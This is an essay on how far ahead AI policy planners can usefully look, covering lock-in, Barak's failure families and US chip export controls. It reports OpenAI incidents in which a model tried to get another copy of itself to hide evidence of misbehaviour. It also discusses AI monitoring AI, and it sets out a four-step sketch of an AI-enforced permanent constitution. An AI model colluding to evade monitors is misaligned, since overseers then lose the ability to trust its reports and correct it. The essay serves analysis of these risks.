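A funder can put rough numbers on these conditions. For example, it might think there is a 70% chance that the outcome is still open, a 50% chance that a new programme will still have an effect in 2034, and a 75% chance that the effect will be good, with a 25% chance that it will be equally bad. Subtracting the chance of harm from the chance of benefit leaves 50%. The programme is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 18% of what it would be worth if the funder were certain that the outcome was open and that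 the effect would last and be good. If good and bad effects were equally likely, the programme would be worth nothing, however long its effects lasted.

A policy is also less likely to survive over a longer period. If a policy has a 10% chance of being reversed each year, it has an 81% chance of surviving until the end of 2028 and a 43% chance of surviving until the end of 2034. With a 30% annual chance, the figures are 49% and 6%. Some AI policies have lasted only months. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for exports of advanced AI chips and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The work done in 2024 to draft the rule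 therefore had almost no effect on 2025, let alone 2034.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology is usually easiest to change early on, when nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review essay, explains that change becomes difficult because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and those who benefit from it resist attempts to control it.

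Suppose the chance of picking the right direction for AI policy rises steadily from 55% today to 90% in eight years, while the chance of being able to change anything falls steadily from 80% to 10%. A 55% chance of being right is only 10 points higher than the 45% chance of being wrong, so acting today is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Waiting eight years gives 0.1 × 0.8, also 0.08. By 2030, four years from now, both factors are 0.45, so acting then is worth about 0.20. On these invented figures, 2030 is the best time to make a rule that is hard to undo. But if transformative AI arrives in 2028, people may lose control before they have learned much.

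Rather than rely on better forecasting, Collingridge wanted people to keep technologies easy to correct, so that they could fix mistakes after discovering them. For the 2030s, this favours work that keeps later choices open over work that makes them now. For example, a law requiring AI companies to report accidents doesn't commit a government to any particular policy, but without it, the government of 2032 may have no records on which to base one.

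### Fading influence and lock-in

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that most actions leave little trace after a few decades. Economists who compared the most and least heavily bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam half a century later found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found a few effects that may have lasted for centuries, such as lower social trust in the African regions that the slave trade hit hardest. But other researchers dispute many of these findings, and most of the causes also had enormous effects at the time.

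Thorstad also doubts that people can tell which long-run effects will be good. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, and it is still very hard to say whether that was for the better. He borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson for how far to trust a noisy forecast. A person who starts with no idea whether a project will help or harm should multiply the forecast benefit by:

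D = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the forecast's errors ÷ variance of the true values)

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. If the errors have the same variance as the true values, D is one half, and a forecast benefit of 10 units should count as 5. If the errors have nine times the variance, the same forecast should count as 1. A planner who finds 2034 that much harder to foresee than 2028 would need a far larger forecast benefit to justify work aimed at the later year.

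Thorstad argues against people who think the effects of their actions over thousands of years usually matter most. His evidence is a weaker objection to plans for the next decade. Hiroshima took about ten years to regain its population, so someone in 1945 who expected the bombing to still matter five years later would have been right.

MacAskill agrees that influence has usually faded, but he thinks AI could change that. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of his "Better Futures" essays, he compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Rulers have lost their grip on the future because they died, their successors had different values, or rivals, disasters and inventions upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove these obstacles. A dominant government could, for example, make a constitution almost permanent in four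 steps:

1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it.
2. Give it authority over the AI systems and robots that serve as police and soldiers.
3. Store copies of it in several places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted from its goals.

Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design successors who share their values. If a state had no rivals and every major technology had already been discovered, it would face few surprises.

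MacAskill, following Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as some feature of the long-run future going from very uncertain to much less uncertain. Society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence, its government may keep changing for centuries, but it will be settled which country shaped the future.

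MacAskill imagines a government that can at first secure its power for only ten years. It uses those ten years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. If the chance of losing power started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

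MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. That is his judgement, and nobody has tested an AI-enforced constitution for even a year. But lock-in could matter to planners even if he is wrong about it lasting thousands of years. If influence fades until transformative AI arrives and then stops fading, an action taken now only has to survive until then. With a 10% annual chance of reversal, the invented forecaster would give it about a 43% chance of surviving that long. Almost nine tenths of that 43% comes from cases where transformative AI arrives by 2034, because few actions would survive until 2040 or 2050.

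The long-run case for preventing an AI takeover also depends on judging which long-run future is better, which some people think nobody can do. An AI that seized control would probably build a civilisation of its own, so preventing the takeover improves the distant future only if a human-led civilisation would be better. MacAskill suspects that most readers will think it would be, but he sees no strong reason to accept that judgement while refusing to compare, say, a world led by the United States with one led by China.

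### Goals for ten years ahead

Some people make planning for the 2030s more manageable by choosing intermediate goals, which describe a good state of affairs in about ten years without describing the final destination. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose model compared early and late arrivals, proposed an exercise for this in 2022. He thought that people concerned with the long-term future had written a lot about ultimate outcomes and immediate plans but little about the time between them. He offered some things that might be better or worse in ten years, and described how he would like each to turn out:

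- Research priorities: public funders take care to develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.
- Pandemics: monitoring and early response make a civilisation-ending outbreak almost impossible.
- Culture: there is deeply inspiring art and a widespread sense of hope.
- AI alignment: a textbook sets out the problem in precise technical terms.
- Social media: it is less addictive and no longer amplifies extreme views.
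- Knowledge: fact-checking institutions are stronger, and people have better language for discussing where beliefs come from.
- Rent-seeking: society has better ways to stop people from getting rich without producing anything.
- International relations: tensions between the great powers are low.

In 2022, Cotton-Barratt wanted ten-year goals precise enough that someone who woke up in 2032, within the period in dispute, could tell whether people had reached them. He admitted that his examples weren't that precise. "Better pandemic monitoring" would be precise enough if it became, for instance, "the 50 largest cities test their sewage for new viruses every week".

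The goals also differ in how well they meet the conditions for steering. Almost everyone wants fewer pandemics and calmer relations between great powers. A disease-monitoring network keeps working as long as someone funds it, but one crisis in 2031 could undo ten years of diplomacy. No later decision can undo a textbook, though a new kind of AI could make it obsolete.

MacAskill applies the same idea to the whole of society. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that people should aim for what he calls a viatopia, a society well placed to find its way to an excellent future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares this to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but gets a good education because it keeps options open.

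MacAskill rejects two alternatives. One is to design an ideal society and work directly toward it. Thinkers since Plato have designed such societies, and many now look appalling, so today's designs will probably look just as bad to our descendants. The other is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. He sees merit in this, but expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some larger aim to decide which to tackle first. Without one, they can't say whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

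A viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal: material abundance, scientific knowledge, ways to trade and avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win. MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that the American Constitutional Convention was a useful comparison because it established a way of making decisions rather than a particular outcome.

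This list is provisional, and some of its items conflict. MacAskill wants the new institutions to be hard to overturn, but that would also make any mistakes in their design hard to correct. One possible compromise is the "explicitly temporary commitments" listed in the contents of MacAskill's *Better Futures*. For example, a treaty that expires in 2036 unless governments renew it would let them reconsider whether it was a good idea.

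Reducing the risk of catastrophe may also require a few people to hold a great deal of power. MacAskill says many people who worry about human extinction favour this, because a single authority could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI or biological weapons. He thinks concentrating power this way would probably prevent a good future, because any single ruler is likely to be wrong about ethics and would have nobody to argue with. The people who win absolute power are also often unusually cruel, he says.

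If governments do build superintelligence together, MacAskill would rather have several democracies in charge than one. If each of five democracies independently has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five do is about 0.03%. But the chance that at least one does is 67%, so the other members would need a way to restrain it. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, though, because the same AI-driven unemployment or propaganda could strain all five at once.

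### Barak's five families of bad outcomes

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, starts from an imagined failure and works backwards to its causes. He says the year in the title could be any from 2030 to 2040, and he isn't predicting when powerful AI will arrive. He chose to look five to ten years ahead because uncertainty about AI grows exponentially with time.

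He groups the ways things could go very badly into five overlapping categories. For each category, the table lists one possible remedy and a danger that the remedy could make worse.

| Family | What happens | A possible remedy | What the remedy could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | People use AI for a devastating cyberattack or biological attack | Restrict access to strong models | Concentration of power |
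| Loss of control | AI disempowers people or causes mass harm | Pause AI development | Secret races, and the dominance of today's leaders |
| Concentration of power | A few people take control of a democratic country | Give strong AI to many people | Misuse |
| Authoritarian shift | Authoritarian countries gain power over democracies | Speed up AI in democracies | Loss of control |
| "Hot mess" | Many smaller failures add up to disaster | Spread the economic gains widely | Disruption, if the gains depend on very fast growth |

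Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through the hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which grew into a global conflict that nobody had intended. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, which slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and bars the public from new models, leaving the best systems to AI companies and national security agencies. China sees this and begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and strikes first.

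None of the early steps is a catastrophe, but each makes the next more likely. Even without such links, several moderate problems can easily coincide. If six independent problems each have a 30% chance of happening by 2034, there is about a 26% chance that at least three will. Links between them would raise that figure.

Barak doesn't assign a probability to any of the families, and he defines the hot mess as both "none of the above" and "all of the above". Such a broad category would probably rank as the most likely whatever the evidence. But his example is a useful warning for planners who focus on the year powerful AI arrives. Even if it arrived safely in 2028, unemployment, distrust and rivalry could build up afterwards and lead to disaster in 2033.

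### Restricting access to strong models

Barak's main point is that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. For example, restricting access to the strongest models to keep them from terrorists would also keep them from journalists, courts, opposition parties and hospitals with poor computer security. Only governments and AI companies would still have access, and Barak thinks they would use the models for the most sensitive work, out of public view.

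How the trade-off comes out depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose releasing a new model to everyone adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophic misuse, and restricting it cuts that to 0.5. After a year, freely available models catch up, so the restriction prevents no further misuse. But for every year it stays in force, it adds 0.4 points to the risk that a small group takes permanent control:

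| How long the restriction lasts | Misuse risk avoided | Concentration risk added | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 points | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 years | 1.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 4 years | 1.5 points | 1.6 points | −0.1 points |
| 8 years | 1.5 points | 3.2 points | −1.7 points |

A planner who looks only two years ahead would support the restriction without asking how it ends, while one who looks eight years ahead might support it only with an expiry date. That date could be hard to enforce for the reason Collingridge gave: the companies and agencies with special access would have an interest in keeping that access. A longer restriction could be worthwhile if freely available models never caught up, or if one attack could kill millions.

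Barak accepts some limits, but wants them to be narrow and to address measurable risks. He sees a model's refusal to answer questions about biological weapons as a way to gain time for better defences, such as vaccines and the screening of DNA orders. He would otherwise rely more on monitoring. He argues that a North Korean intelligence officer may as well try an American model if the only risk is a refusal, but might not if monitoring could expose the whole plan.

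Monitoring on that scale requires AI to watch AI, which works only if the monitors are honest. Barak thinks current models may cheat on a task or misunderstand it but don't secretly pursue goals of their own, so one copy of a model can be trusted to report on another. Readers of his essay disagreed, citing incidents reported by OpenAI in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Barak answered that monitors had caught these attempts, and could do so because collusion wasn't widespread. If collusion becomes widespread as AI grows more capable, his plan for broad access would lose its main safeguard. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling its models widely, although Barak says his views are his own.

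He does recommend some measures that would help against most of the dangers at once, including research on controlling AI, stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and better AI for the bodies that oversee governments. These measures don't depend on knowing which failure will come first.

### American controls on AI chips

American export controls on chips are the best real test of whether a policy can look good over a few years and bad over ten. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, introduced them in October 2022 to limit both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. In December 2024 the bureau extended them to the fast memory that AI chips need. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, that update aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

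Ord, in his Forethought essay, thinks the US chip export controls may well have backfired by 2035. By then they will have given China 13 years of extra reason to build its own chip industry, and it could be ahead. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines. Wang doubts that superintelligence would give any country a decisive advantage, but he explains that the controls made sense to officials who expected one soon, because China's chipmaking capacity a decade later would hardly matter if the contest ended within a few years.

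An invented example shows when the policy might turn against its authors. Suppose that in 2026 China could import 100 units of computing power a year without controls but gets only 30 with them, and that it makes 10 units itself. Without controls, its own production grows 30% a year. With them, Chinese companies have more reason to buy domestic chips, so production might grow faster:

| Policy and growth of Chinese production | Total in 2028 | Total in 2033 | Total in 2035 |
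|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, 30% a year | 117 | 163 | 206 |
| Controls, 50% a year | 53 | 201 | 414 |
| Controls, 40% a year | 50 | 135 | 237 |
| Controls, 30% a year | 47 | 93 | 136 |

In 2028, the controls cut China's supply by more than half in every case. By 2035, they have increased supply if they raised growth to 40% or 50%, but not if growth stayed at 30%. The table overstates the chance that the controls backfire, because it assumes that imports would never grow. Controls on chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but the growth rate also depends on separate controls on chip-making equipment, which stop Huawei from making as many chips as those companies want.

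Evidence from 2026 shows that the controls are slowing China down for now. Since mid-November, the Chinese company DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to free up computing power for training. Its rival Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after releasing a flagship model in July. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* also reports that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had seen research slow repeatedly over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power.

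Until November, Chinese companies could take advantage of a large legal gap. A rule from October 2023 banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies built data centres in south-east Asia to rent out computing power, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. This is a small-scale example of Collingridge's dilemma. Officials could have closed the gap with a sentence in 2023, but by 2026 an industry, its lenders and several governments depended on it.

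The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far too few to train a leading model. The limit applies to the combined power of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting work between buildings. The rule also covers chips already in place, and it requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

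Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but The Business Times reports that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September, Anthropic said it had detected almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation. Counting delayed Chinese models will therefore overstate the effect of the chip controls.

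Scarcity has also pushed Chinese companies to get more from the chips they have. Z.AI released a smaller model in November that it says can match models about three to four times its size. If such improvements continue, a limit on computing power in 2026 may restrict Chinese AI much less in 2034.

Progress on Chinese chips is harder to judge. The Hindustan Times report puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips. If that gap held, China would not make today's best chips until at least 2036. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. It has put many of them in a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027 and more for 2028 and 2029, but the 2027 chips will still be weaker than Nvidia's best.

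People disagree about how much of this effort the controls caused. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that China should keep depending on American technology. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, thinks the Chinese government has already decided to build or steal the technology whatever Washington does. If Kuiken is right, selling more chips to China wouldn't have prevented a domestic industry, and the controls have done the United States little long-term harm. Rui Ma, who founded a research company that follows Chinese technology, thinks tighter controls could speed up China's work on chips, but that results will take a while.

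Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but that the switch to domestic chips will make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. This is close to Ord's concern, though becoming less vulnerable is a much weaker result than getting ahead.

A delay is also useful only if someone uses the time well. The United States could spend a longer lead on safety research, or it could race ahead. Barak thinks export controls can gain some time, but the United States and its allies ultimately have to build more computing power, energy and infrastructure of their own. In his hot-mess example, fear of American AI hidden from public view drives China to start a secret programme.

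Nobody knows yet whether the new rule will last. BIS will take comments until January 19, 2027, and some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17 to get permission to continue, which BIS will decide case by case. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to a possible legal weakness. BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. BIS also said the rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction, which the law firm takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are looking for data centres in Europe and the United States that they could use through local firms.

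The most informative result may come from DeepSeek, which has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. If V5 comes close to the best American models, Chinese companies will have shown that they can train leading AI without Nvidia, and the controls will probably have much less effect in the 2030s. If the training fails or takes far longer than planned, the controls will have delayed Chinese AI more than Ord expects. Even if V5 succeeds, Huawei would still need to make enough chips for everyone else.
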